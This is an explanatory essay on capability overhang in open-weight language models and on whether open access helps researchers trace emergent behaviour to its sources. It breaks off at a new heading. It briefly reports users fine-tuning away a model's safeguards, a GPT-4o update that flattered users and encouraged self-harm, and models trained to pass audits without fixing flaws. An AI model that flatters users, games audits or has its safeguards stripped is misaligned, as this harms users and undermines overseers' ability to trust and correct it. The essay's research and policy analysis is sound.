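# Capability overhang in open models, and whether open access helps researchers trace emergent behaviour to its sources

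## What capability overhang, emergent behaviour and open access mean

Capability overhang is the gap between what people have shown an AI model can do and what it could do with better methods of use or modest further training. Every model probably has some. It is a particular problem for models that developers publish for anyone to download, because the developer can't recall the copies. Critics of such releases argue that they speed up the discovery of hidden abilities, including dangerous ones. Supporters argue that outside researchers need the published model to trace unexpected behaviour to its sources. Writers on both sides use the key terms loosely, especially "overhang" and "emergent".

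### How a model is made

Most of the models in question are large language models, programs that take in text and produce more text. Numbers called weights determine how such a program turns input into output. Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of them. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them automatically.

In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict each successive word fragment in an enormous body of text. After each prediction, the training procedure changes the weights slightly to make the right fragment more likely next time. The average error is called the pretraining loss, and it falls as training goes on. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or add five more questions, since the training text contains documents of both kinds.

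Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks over many steps. The developer trains the model further on examples of good answers, or uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training makes the higher-rated kind more frequent. Both methods change the weights that pretraining produced. Fine-tuning, the general name for further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, also changes them, and anyone who has the weights can do it. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which preserve the model as it was at successive points.

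The abilities a model shows depend heavily on how people run it. A user can include worked examples in the prompt, or draw fifty answers and keep the best one. A harness is the software around a model that supplies tools, memory, instructions and retries. It can enable a model that otherwise writes single answers to work through a long task. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability, whether by prompting, sampling, tools or further training.

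### Capability overhang as a quantity

In the week that OpenAI announced GPT-4, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, wrote in issue 321 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that the model had a capability overhang, as GPT-3 had before it (Clark, 2023). GPT-4 did much better than its predecessors on hard tests, accepted images and could take in far longer texts. Clark wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners had "a clue as to the true extent of GPT-4's capability surface", and that users would find it out over the following years through "a process of collective discovery". He added that nobody therefore knew the full range of possible misuses either.

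GPT-4 was a closed model, meaning that OpenAI kept the weights and let people use the model through a service with controls on it. So the overhang, as Clark described it, doesn't depend on a model being open. Publishing a model's weights changes who can look for hidden abilities, which methods they can use, and what the developer can do once somebody finds one.

The same issue of the newsletter has an early example of how little it can cost to look for latent capabilities, which are abilities that a model's weights already support but that ordinary use or testing does not show. Researchers at Stanford took LLaMA, a model whose weights had leaked from Facebook's lab, and fine-tuned it for about $600 in total, using demonstrations they had generated with one of OpenAI's models. In a blind comparison, their model, Alpaca, won 90 times and OpenAI's won 89. The example is slightly awkward because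 the demonstrations came from a stronger model, so some of Alpaca's gain may have been new to the weights.

In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), writing from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, treat capability overhang as the difference in performance between a model and its enhanced states, though they give no formula for it. They sort the ways of enhancing a finished model into three kinds. Inference gain comes from using more computation while the model answers. In one of their examples, the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B performed on a par with OpenAI's larger o3-mini once researchers applied a technique for doing this. Systems gain comes from harnesses, tools, elaborate prompting and fine-tuning for a narrow use. Asset gain comes from combining the model with something its developer lacked, such as classified data.

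Let $S_0$ be the score that testers measured at release, $S(m)$ the score that the same model reaches when somebody applies method $m$, and $K(t)$ the set of methods known at time $t$. For a spending limit $c$, the overhang is

$$O(t, c) = \max_{m \in K(t),\ \mathrm{cost}(m) \le c} S(m) - S_0$$

That is, the best score anyone could reach at time $t$ with known methods and a budget of $c$, minus the score at release.

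In a hypothetical example, a model scores 30 out of 100 at release. A harness that costs $5,000 to build and run raises the score to 45, and fine-tuning that costs $200,000 raises it to 60. For users with the same weights, the overhang is 15 points for a group with $10,000 to spend, 30 for a company with $500,000, and zero for a hobbyist with $500.

The cost limit is therefore part of the definition, and a claim about a model's overhang is incomplete without it. With no limit, the number would mean little, since someone with enough money could more or less train a new model on top of the old one. Goemans and colleagues report that developers are moving towards testing what an actor with given resources could elicit within a given time.

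The other terms can change too. If the developer had built the harness itself and reported 45 on release day, the company's overhang would be 15 points, with no change to the model. $K(t)$ also grows over time. A method invented two years after release raises a model's measured overhang without changing its weights, so any figure published today is a lower bound on what the weights allow.

A gain in points on one test is also hard to compare with a gain on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed measuring improvements by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. They surveyed published techniques and ran no experiments of their own. Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute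 would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The models in that survey are now old, so the multipliers may not apply to newer ones. The part that matters for the formula is the gap in cost between training a model and improving it, because it determines how many people fall above a given $c$.

Two other uses of "overhang" cause confusion. In the older one, found in AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, the term means that enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody writes the software, so the first such system could quickly become many. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a short forum post, reports that researchers define even this usage in several ways, and that the author's friends gave different answers when asked.

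OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) uses the term in its newer sense, to mean the gap between what AI tools can do and what ordinary people do with them. OpenAI measured this gap by how much reasoning the model does for each user, and found that subscribers at the 95th percentile used seven times as much as the median subscriber to the same plan. Closing the gap takes habit and instruction, and heavy users may be doing nothing that would surprise OpenAI's staff. Capability overhang in Clark's sense concerns abilities that nobody, including the developer, has shown yet.

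### Two meanings of "emergent"

In one sense, an emergent ability is one that appears abruptly as models grow. This definition comes from Wei and colleagues (2022), who borrowed the idea from the physicist Philip Anderson's essay "More is Different". *Emergence* (2025) quotes them as calling an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For tasks given in a prompt with a few worked examples, this means that models perform no better than chance up to some scale and well above chance beyond it. If abilities do arrive this way, tests on small models don't show which abilities will emerge in larger ones.

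Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2023 that the jumps might be an artefact of scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their point that all-or-nothing metrics such as exact match show sharp jumps, while underlying measures such as the probability of each correct fragment improve smoothly and predictably with scale.

When a chart counts only exact matches, steady improvement on each part of an answer can look like a long flat line followed by a leap. Suppose an answer has ten parts, the model gets each part right with probability $p$, and the errors are independent. The chance of a perfect answer is then $p^{10}$, which is about 0.1% when $p$ is 0.5, under 3% at 0.7, 35% at 0.9 and 82% at 0.98.

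Du and colleagues challenged this objection by plotting abilities against pretraining loss instead of model size, which others had used. In a passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they conclude that abilities appear once the loss reaches a tipping point and that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point". They proposed redefining emergence in terms of loss. However, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that two models with matching perplexity, a measure derived from the loss, differed dramatically in their abilities.

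*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) fits Schaeffer's side better. The researchers tested 19 models on problems that need several steps of reasoning. Scores stayed near zero as training compute grew, then rose sharply. The researchers then looked at the separate steps, fitted a regression to the weaker models and used it to predict the performance of the five strongest. The prediction worked at every intermediate step and failed only at the last one, which in one set of problems was a simple division. Since simple division is not an ability that only large models have, they suggest that errors accumulate along the chain, which is the $p^{10}$ effect again. The evidence comes from a single benchmark and few models.

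Much of the suddenness therefore seems to come from the scoring, though Du's threshold gives reason to think that some of it doesn't. The jumps still matter to someone who needs the whole task done, because a model that reliably does nine tenths of it is no use to them, and they will experience the last improvement as a leap. The dispute also matters for capability overhang, because a test that accepts only perfect answers can give a model zero even when it has most of the ability being tested.

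In the second sense, "emergent" describes behaviour that nobody deliberately trained, whether it appeared suddenly or gradually. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which researchers train a model on a narrow set of bad examples and it becomes harmful across a broad range of unrelated subjects. The argument about metrics mostly doesn't apply to this sense, because the question is why the behaviour appeared at all.

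### What counts as the source of a behaviour

If a chatbot starts to praise its users' worst ideas, the source of that behaviour could mean the training data, the training stage or the internal mechanism. Data attribution looks for the source in the training data by estimating which examples caused a given output or behaviour. Finding the training stage involves checking whether the base model also flatters people or whether the flattery began with reinforcement learning. The internal mechanism is the part of the model's computation that produces the flattery, which a researcher can test by suppressing that part and seeing whether the flattery stops.

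These are separate findings, and establishing one doesn't establish the others. A researcher who can switch off the flattery inside the model may not know which documents caused it. Someone who knows it arose in post-training still doesn't know whether the example answers or the scoring procedure caused it. Each finding also requires different materials, so it matters exactly what a developer publishes.

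### Degrees of openness

Many closed models are available to the public through an API, which lets users' programs send text to the developer's machines and get text back. The developer can monitor that traffic, change the model or shut it off. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Some developers also publish intermediate checkpoints, and a few publish fully open models, which include the weights, checkpoints, training data and training code.

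| What outsiders get | What they can do with it | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|
| API only | Prompt the model, build harnesses, fine-tune where the developer offers it | A view of the internal computation; a copy that survives withdrawal |
| Weights | Run and fine-tune the model without permission; read and alter its internal computation | The training data; the model's earlier states |
| Weights and checkpoints | Find out when in training a behaviour appeared | The training data |
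| Everything | Search the data; retrain with some of the data removed | Often the computing power to retrain at full size |

The step from the first row to the second matters most for elicitation, because users can then fine-tune the model without anyone's consent and train away the developer's safeguards. Tracing a behaviour to training data benefits most from the step to the last row.

Common labels do not match the table's rows exactly. Companies often call a model "open source" when they have published little beyond the weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, issued a definition for AI in 2024. It asks for the code and detailed information about the training data, but not the data themselves, so a model can meet it without being fully open. Separately, some licences forbid military or commercial use, which binds a law-abiding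 company but does little to stop anyone else who has the file. Fully open models are rare; one is Apertus, which a Swiss consortium released in September 2025. The table does not include controlled access, in which approved outsiders study or fine-tune a model that stays on its developer's or a host's machines.

### How far open models trail closed ones

How much this matters depends partly on how good the downloadable models are. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since the start of the year. The average gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025 found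 a gap of three months and about 7 points.

The method favours open models because it counts a statistical near-tie as catching up. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. When Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher, the lag grew from four months to six.

The real lag may be longer still. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones. It also notes that leading closed companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although it warns that some private tests may have run the open models through hosting services that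 degrade them.

The index also relies on the scores models reached under the settings testers happened to use, so it leaves out most of an open model's overhang. Goemans and colleagues point to DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model that outperformed Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text.

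## The case that releasing weights speeds up the discovery of hidden capabilities

Some researchers think that capability overhang matters more when the developer has published the weights. Assembled from its supporters' writings, the argument has five premises:

1. A developer does not know the full range of a model's abilities when it releases the model.
2. People who have the weights can use methods that an API does not allow. They can fine-tune without restriction, run their own reinforcement learning, merge the model's weights with another model's, or edit its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it runs.
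3. Many groups start searching at once, with different aims and skills.
4. What one group finds, others can copy and build on.
5. The developer cannot withdraw the weights.

Therefore tests before release understate what the developer has released.

Releasing a model's weights speeds up the discovery of hidden capabilities because the developer does not know everything the model can do, and the weights give users a wider choice of methods for finding out. This holds only if the developer has not already tried those methods itself. How soon somebody finds what the developer's tests missed depends partly on how many people are searching and how widely their findings spread. The developer cannot recall the weights after release, which limits how it can respond to those findings.

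### Who makes the argument

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues set out most of these premises in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They wrote that people had often discovered a model's capabilities only after its deployment, and granted that nobody can be sure of having seen everything even a closed model might do. But users can fine-tune an open model and connect it to other systems, which can shift its range of behaviour in ways "untestable at the pre-release stage". Seger and colleagues concluded that some highly capable models, which they expected in the near future, would be too risky to publish, at least at first. They thought open release had done more good than harm up to then, so their case rested on a forecast about later models.

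In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) apply the term "capability overhangs" directly to open-weight models and say that researchers don't understand these overhangs well. In their example, a little fine-tuning combined with longer reasoning raised a model's performance well above the advertised level. They also report that research on modified models has mostly covered fine-tuning, with less work on merging or pruning (deleting some of the weights). To their knowledge, OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer reported testing it under deliberately harmful fine-tuning before release.

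Much of the argument's current strength comes from that last finding, but the finding also weakens the claim that the problem is inherent in open release. A developer has the weights first and could try many of the users' methods before release. It would still miss methods not yet invented, and it has fewer people and less time than the public, but the gap between what its tests find and what the released model can do would be smaller.

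Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts that released weights cannot be withdrawn but is more guarded about the rest of the argument. In a post that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, he wrote that open-weight models potentially carry a higher risk than closed ones, both for this reason and because it is very hard to put guardrails on them or monitor their use. US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and some people had accused Anthropic, which sells closed models, of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated one. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and pointed out that a ban on American businesses would do little about people who mean harm, since few of them are legitimate American businesses.

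He wants all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to undergo mandatory safety testing before release. He thinks the tests should determine whether open models are more dangerous, and he doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. But if tests on the model as shipped understate what users can get from it, as argued above, making those tests mandatory won't fix the problem. The tests would also have to include modified versions of the model, as Casper and colleagues recommend.

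### The effect of many searchers

Suppose that a model has a hidden ability and that each group looking for it has a probability $p$ of finding it. If $n$ groups search independently, the probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If $p$ is 1%, ten groups have a 9.6% chance of finding the ability between them, and 500 groups have a 99.3% chance. A developer with ten testing teams would probably release the model without knowing about the ability, and 500 outside groups would almost certainly find it. If the 1% is each group's chance per month, ten groups need about ten and a half months on average to find the ability, while 500 groups usually find it in the first month.

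Real groups are not independent, because they read the same papers, use the same software and work on the same benchmarks. If the 500 groups follow only 20 different approaches, and groups that share an approach all get the same result, the probability of discovery falls from 99.3% to 18%.

The 1% may also be an average over abilities that differ widely. Suppose that each group has a 10% chance of finding one hidden ability in ten, and that no known method can reach the other nine. The average chance is still 1%, but ten groups would find a randomly chosen ability with probability 6.5%, and 500 groups with probability 10%. The extra 490 groups would add only 3.5 percentage points until somebody invents a new method.

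However, once a group publishes a method, others try it on different models and improve it, so later discoveries may come faster than the formula predicts.

The formula has no term for weights. A popular API may have far more users than most downloadable models, and therefore a larger $n$. Publishing the weights can add people whom the API's owner excludes or who can't afford its fees. Publishing has a more distinctive effect on $p$, which is zero for some abilities when people can only send the model text.

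### A discovery that needed the weights

LLaMA, Meta's 2023 model family, had a context window of 2,048 tokens, meaning it could read at most that many word fragments at a time. It broke down on longer texts. The usual measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. On a set of books, the version with 7 billion weights had a perplexity of 7.2 at 2,048 tokens and more than 1,000 at 4,096.

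The trouble came from how LLaMA encodes word order. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it groups into pairs. It rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position in the text, and some pairs rotate faster than others. When the model compares two tokens, their positions affect the result only through the distance between them. LLaMA was not trained on distances above 2,048, and beyond that range the comparison scores could become enormous.

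Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, solved this by squeezing the positions. To make a model trained on $L$ tokens read $L'$ tokens, they replaced each position $m$ with

$$m' = m \cdot \frac{L}{L'}$$

If $L$ is 2,048 and $L'$ is 8,192, token number 8,000 gets position 2,000, and neighbouring tokens are a quarter of a step apart. A pair of numbers can rotate by a fraction of a step as easily as by a whole one, so all the distances fall within the range the model was trained on.

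Without any training, rescaling the positions brought the perplexity at 8,192 tokens down to 16.10. After 200 steps of fine-tuning it was 7.12, and after 1,000 steps it was 6.95, which is better than the original model's perplexity at its original length. Fine-tuning without the rescaling hardly worked. To test this, the researchers hid a five-digit number in a long stretch of filler text and checked how far back the model could retrieve it. After 10,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, that distance had grown only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens, whereas models with rescaled positions could retrieve the number from anywhere in their new window after 200 steps. At the largest window, 32,768 tokens, the 7-billion-weight model's score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about short passages, fell from 76.1 to 64.7.

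Just before the four researchers, all at Meta, released the paper, they learned that a hobbyist known as kaiokendev had published a blog post that used the same idea and extended the context window to about 8,000 tokens. Users on Reddit and GitHub had already adopted it and found that a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute seemed to be enough.

The improvements came quickly. One user, bloc97, saw that squeezing every pair equally damages the fast-turning ones, which the model needs to tell apart words that are close together, and proposed squeezing those less. Another, emozilla, posted a variant on Reddit that adjusts the squeeze to the length of the text and works without fine-tuning. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta and Alibaba soon used these two methods in Code Llama and Qwen 7B. Peng is bloc97 and Quesnelle is emozilla, according to the Reddit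 names printed under the title in the paper's first version. Their combined method extended the context window of Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, to 128,000 tokens by fine-tuning on less than 0.1% as much data as the original pretraining used.

An API user could not have done any of this, because the rotation happens inside the model. It is harder to say how much time releasing the weights saved. The Meta researchers would have had the weights even without a public release, and they reached the first result at about the same time as the hobbyist. The release probably mattered more for later work, since people outside Meta extended the method from 32,000 tokens in June to 128,000 in September.

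LLaMA is also an odd example of a developer choosing to publish. According to Seger and colleagues, Meta had been approving researchers one at a time, and the weights leaked a week later. Many of the hobbyists were probably using leaked copies.

### A discovery that came through an API

In 2022, outsiders found a large hidden ability in a model whose weights they never saw. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested text-davinci-002, a descendant of GPT-3, through OpenAI's API. They added "Let's think step by step." after each question, where the model's answer would normally begin, and the model continued with a chain of reasoning. They then gave the model the question and its reasoning in a second prompt to get the final answer.

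| Test | Score without the sentence (%) | Score with it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic problems with several steps) | 17.7 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| Joining the last letters of four words | 0.2 | 57.6 |
| AddSub (easier arithmetic) | 72.2 | 69.6 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.8 | 64.6 |

The gains came on problems that need several steps. Easier arithmetic and common-sense questions showed no benefit.

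On StrategyQA, another common-sense test, the score rose from 12.7 to 54.8, but mostly because the original answer prompt had produced a low starting score. When the researchers changed only the words that asked for the final answer, the model scored 54.3 without any step-by-step reasoning. The result on MultiArith held up under both wordings, and a similar jump appeared in Google's PaLM.

Earlier work had already shown that models do better on such problems when the prompt includes worked examples with the reasoning written out. Eight such examples gave 93.0% on MultiArith, more than the single sentence did, but someone had to write them for each kind of task. The sentence takes no effort or skill to use. In the overhang formula, it revealed a gap of 61 points on MultiArith at a spending limit of almost zero, even though OpenAI kept the weights secret.

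Much the same is true of harnesses. Goemans and colleagues point out that once people know the recipe for a harness, it spreads freely, even if the model it was built for stays closed. One of their examples is a complex harness that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in the autumn of 2025. The group needed access to the tool, a commercial product, but not to the weights.

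### Abilities that chat training hides

Some abilities may be hard to see in any chat-trained model. By one second-hand account, Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, tried GPT-4's base model as a writing assistant, and it identified him from his draft. In another story, a programmer gave the same model two paragraphs of an unfinished blog post, and after about two rounds it produced a link to her repository of drafts, with her name in it.

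Training may explain why a chat model would guess who wrote a document less often than a base model. Such a guess helps a base model continue the document. A chat model replies to the writer instead, and post-training discourages confident claims with little support. A guess at a stranger's name looks like one. Most tests also give the chat model a fixed list of tasks, so they are unlikely to reveal an ability that nobody thought to test for, while open-ended use has a better chance of doing so.

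One argument for releasing weights is that open-weight developers often publish the base model as well as the finished assistant, while users of a closed service normally see only the assistant. If the developer publishes only the assistant, people with the weights can still fine-tune it to continue documents again.

The evidence is thin, however, because it consists of anecdotes, with no count of the times the model named the wrong person. GPT-4 was also a closed model, so the people who saw this behaviour had access to the base model but not its weights. A company could get much of the same exploration by offering its base models through an API.

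### What publication adds to wide use

When a model is widely used, many people look for its hidden capabilities, and they share their prompts and harnesses whether or not they can download the model. Wide use therefore mainly explains the part of the speed-up that comes from large numbers of people and methods that are easy to try. The prompt "Let's think step by step" is the clearest example.

Releasing weights makes possible discoveries that require changing the model itself, such as extending LLaMA's context window. Fine-tuning services allow some of these discoveries in closed models, but the company running the service chooses the training methods and can inspect the data. Users who download the weights can also remove a model's safeguards, which can reveal abilities that the safeguards hid.

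Results also spread differently when weights are open. A prompt for a closed model works only until the company changes the model or blocks the prompt. With an open model, a group that has paid for fine-tuning can publish the altered weights, and anyone who downloads them can use the improved model, including people who couldn't afford to find the ability themselves.

Publishing a model's weights is almost the only thing that makes its release irreversible. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. A developer can publish a corrected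 version, but Seger and colleagues note that nobody can make users install it, and that people who want the flaw have a reason to keep the old one. Keeping weights closed only partly protects against this, since they can leak, as LLaMA's did.

A published model's measured overhang at any given budget can only stay level or rise as long as copies exist, because people keep inventing methods. The developer of a closed model can retire it when somebody finds a dangerous use.

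A developer that intends to publish a model's weights could first run the model behind an API. Casper and colleagues recommend this kind of staged release so that developers can watch for unexpected uses and change their plans before releasing the weights. Wide use of the API would reveal many of the abilities that need only a good prompt or harness. It would miss those that depend on altering the model, so the developer would have to rely on its own tests to find them.

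## The case that open access lets outside researchers find where behaviour comes from

Supporters of open release also worry that a model will behave badly and nobody outside the company that made it will be able to find out why. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that his plan to live off lottery tickets is brilliant. Through an API, outsiders can ask it about a thousand other plans and learn a good deal about when it flatters people, but they can't trace the flattery to its source, which might be fawning forum threads in the training text.

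Showing what causes a behaviour requires an intervention. To show that forum threads caused a model's flattery, somebody has to train the model without them, or do something close to that, and see whether the flattery goes away. To show that an internal state causes it, somebody has to change that state. An API lets outsiders change the prompt and, where the company offers it, fine-tune the model. The developer can change anything, but it sells the product and so has a stake in the answer. Supporters of open access conclude that outside researchers need the model too.

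### From EleutherAI to the letter of July 2026

EleutherAI's *Why release a large language model*, from 2021, is an early statement of the case. EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open, and its members were defending their plan to publish such a model. They argued that research on interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, needs access to the model itself, and that small models are not enough because some abilities worth studying appear only in large ones. They also expected the release to add little harm. They thought, though they gave no calculation, that OpenAI had already done more than 99% of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, which showed how simple such a model was to build.

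EleutherAI said it would not release a model with a quadrillion weights, because "no one could know what such a system might be capable of". It accepted the argument from capability overhang for models far larger than any that existed. Its disagreement with critics of open release is therefore partly about where to set the limit on release.

Other groups found that they needed more than the weights. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) noted that earlier research on how language models change during training had overwhelmingly used models or checkpoints that were not public. They released 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, 154 checkpoints of each, and tools to reconstruct exactly which data each model received at each step. In *OLMo*, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) gave a similar reason for publishing everything about the models they built, mainly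 at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. Developers who publish weights often withhold the pretraining data, which makes it hard for others to study how the data affect what a model can do.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how secret pretraining data complicate research on reinforcement learning. The leading open methods all started from open-weight models whose pretraining data are secret. If those data include the test questions, a higher score after reinforcement learning may have little to do with the reinforcement learning, and spurious rewards can raise scores as much as correct ones do.

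Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the black-box access AI companies had mostly given them, which only let them send inputs and see outputs. They compare this to judging software without reading or modifying its source code. An auditor can't try every possible input, so finding no failures doesn't rule them out. A developer that knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because language models' explanations tend not to match how they reached their answers.

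Auditors need black-box tests as well. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats them as the necessary minimum, partly because they show how the system behaves in practice and partly because they work on any architecture. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have access to the weights and training data, but they don't ask developers to publish anything, and they describe ways to give this access while keeping the weights on the developer's servers. Their argument supports the claim that outsiders must look inside a model, but not that everyone must be able to download it.

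The most prominent recent version of this case is Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter dated 24 July 2026 that 25 companies and other organisations signed, including Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face and Mozilla. The signatories wrote that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", while open weights let a broad community examine a model's behaviour, find its vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. They conceded that a developer loses control of the weights it releases and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Several signatories would profit from wider use of open models, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that run them.

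As evidence, the signatories cite open-source software, where they think openness has proved more secure than secrecy. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a programmer can read source code and see what each line does, but nobody can read 2.8 trillion weights that way. A model's closest equivalent to source code is its training data and training code. The signatories want investment in shared datasets and tools, but they don't ask developers to publish their own models' training data.

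### Finding the mechanism

To find an internal mechanism, a researcher has to read or change the model's activations while it runs, so she needs the weights or a service that gives her indirect access to them.

A probe is a small classifier that works from a model's activations. Suppose the researcher wants to know whether the flattering chatbot registers whose idea it is judging. She runs it on 2,000 prompts, half about the user's own ideas and half about other people's, and saves the activations at one layer each time. She trains the probe on 1,500 of the results and tests it on the other 500. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes

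$$w \cdot h + b$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, and $w$ and $b$ are numbers that the probe learns. It guesses "the user's own idea" when the total is above zero. If it guesses right 98% of the time, the information is present at that layer. She has to vary the wording of the prompts, though, or the probe may simply learn to spot the word "my".

A probe can also be informative when it fails. In an example from Casper and colleagues, an auditor suspects that a model panders to the user's politics. If no classifier can predict from the model's activations whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against pandering than a set of reassuring answers. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information. Without an intervention, the researcher doesn't yet know whether the model uses it.

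Activation patching is an intervention. The researcher writes two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "I wrote this poem" and "My neighbour wrote this poem", each followed by the same bad poem. She runs the first prompt and saves the activations. Then she runs the second, but at one layer, at the last word of the poem, she overwrites the activations with those from the first run and lets the computation carry on from there. If the model now praises the neighbour's poem, the state she moved was enough to cause the praise. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the probabilities of praise in the two ordinary runs and $s_p$ the probability after the patch. The share of the effect that the patch reproduces is

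$$\frac{s_p - s_2}{s_1 - s_2}$$

If $s_1$ is 0.9, $s_2$ is 0.2 and $s_p$ is 0.76, the share is 0.8. She repeats this at other layers and words to locate the effect. She should also patch in the opposite direction, from the neighbour's run into the user's. If the praise remains, some other part of the model can produce it too.

Steering pushes the activations along a chosen direction. The researcher averages the activations over many flattering answers and over many frank ones, and subtracts the second average from the first to get a direction $v$. In later runs she replaces $h$ with

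$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

so that a positive $\alpha$ pushes towards flattery and a negative one away from it. If the flattery rises and falls with $\alpha$, the direction can control it. But a hard push may produce the behaviour by a route that the model never takes on its own. To find out what normally happens, she can subtract whatever part of $h$ lies along $v$, leave the rest alone, and check whether the flattery disappears from ordinary conversations.

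Other people can repeat such experiments only if the model stays the same. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, complained that closed models such as ChatGPT change from day to day and that their owner often withdraws them. Downloaded weights don't change. But the three researchers also have doubts about searching for mechanisms. Techniques for looking inside older recurrent networks often did not carry over to transformers, the design that replaced them, and the next design may make today's techniques useless too. They recommend more work on describing what models do from the outside.

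### Finding the training stage

The researcher runs the same test on each checkpoint to find the training stage at which the behaviour first appears.

How precisely researchers can tell when a behaviour appeared depends on how many checkpoints the developer saved. For Pythia, Biderman and colleagues saved one every 1,000 training steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens, and ten more during the first 512 steps. If a behaviour is absent from one regular checkpoint and present in the next, researchers can look up the text the model was trained on between the two. Ai2 released checkpoints from every stage of Olmo 3. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 42 of them, spread over the three stages of the base model's training.

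With an ordinary open-weight model, outsiders may have only the base model and the finished assistant to compare, and some developers don't publish the base model. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, the open-weight model they most often compare with their own, has no released base model.

The point in training when a behaviour first appears is a clue to its cause, but it can mislead. Flattery, for example, might first appear in post-training and still depend on something the model learned from pretraining text.

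### Searching the training text

The most direct way to look for a source in the data is to search for the model's own words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool Ai2 uses to do this for its OLMo models. The largest model's training data contain 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, far too many to read for every query. So Ai2 takes the text that starts at each position in the data and sorts all these texts alphabetically. This puts every occurrence of a phrase together, like words with the same beginning in a dictionary, and a computer can find them by halving the search range about 42 times.

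The tool finds the longest stretches of the model's answer that appear word for word in the training data. To pick the most distinctive ones, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest results. It then fetches up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by relevance. The whole process takes about four and a half seconds. A user needs the model's output and the training data, but not the weights.

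Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the model's output. In one of their examples, the model writes "I'm going on an adventure" in a Tolkien-style story, and the tool finds hobbit fan fiction containing the same words. The model might well have written them without that document. The search also misses text the model has rephrased. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that the tool did well on code fragments of 7 tokens but poorly on those longer than 15 once someone had renamed the variables.

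A model's choices are even harder to trace this way. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) put moral questions to OLMo 2 and searched the model's training data for the wording of its answers. Of the matching text, 86% was in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in its decision. This may be mostly because the decision is presumably much shorter than the reasoning, but either way the search does little to explain why the model decided as it did.

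People can also search a dataset without any particular output in mind. Casper and colleagues point out that outside audits of widely used training sets have found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

### Estimating the influence of one training example

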